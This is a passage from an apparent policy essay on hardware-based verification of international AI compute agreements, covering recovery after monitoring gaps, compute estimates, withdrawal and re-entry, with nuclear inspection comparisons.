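How hard it is to restore trust depends on the parts. Inspectors can re-examine or replace an optical splitter within minutes. Examining a leading-edge processor makes it unusable, so they would have to replace it with one from the sealed store. A checking machine with eight GPUs could be working again soon, whereas a site with 100,000 chips that attest their own work might never regain the same level of trust. Trust is therefore much easier to restore in designs that place simple devices around untrusted chips.

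New hardware doesn't show what the data centre computed during the gap, but the verifier can calculate an upper limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s could do about 9 × 10²³ operations in six hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same site nearly three days. A treaty could treat short gaps as a nuisance and long ones as possible violations, but six hours would be plenty of time to train an existing model in forbidden ways or copy it to a disk.

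#### Leaving the agreement

A party may also end the monitoring deliberately. The prover could then use its data centre freely, and the verifier would have only hashes. The prover would also gain control of any verifier devices in the building, so these devices should erase their keys if someone opens them. Losing the devices would matter little if the two sides had published the designs from the start.

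Harack and colleagues discuss ways to make states lose more if they leave an agreement. AI chips could require regular licences from the verifier, so that they would stop working properly once the prover left. This would not work if the prover licensed its own chips. States could also move some of their AI chips to neutral countries, gradually and in step with each other, so that a state would lose those chips if it left. Either measure would make an agreement more stable, but states may refuse to give other countries so much power over their AI industries.

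#### Starting again

If the party later returns, the two sides can still use the designs, reviewed source code and agreed procedures, but they would need new keys and a fresh inspection of the hardware. A gap in the record of past computations is harder to repair. In 2022, Iran removed International Atomic Energy Agency surveillance cameras from some of its nuclear sites. The agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and couldn't reconstruct the missing record.

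South Africa's case went better. After the country gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors used years of plant records to work out how much uranium it had enriched, and found no sign that any was missing. A returning prover could hand over its electricity records and let the checking machine rerun a sample of the work the prover claims to have done. But inspectors in South Africa could compare the records with the uranium they found, whereas a model can be copied, so destroying every copy the prover declares would not show that none remains.
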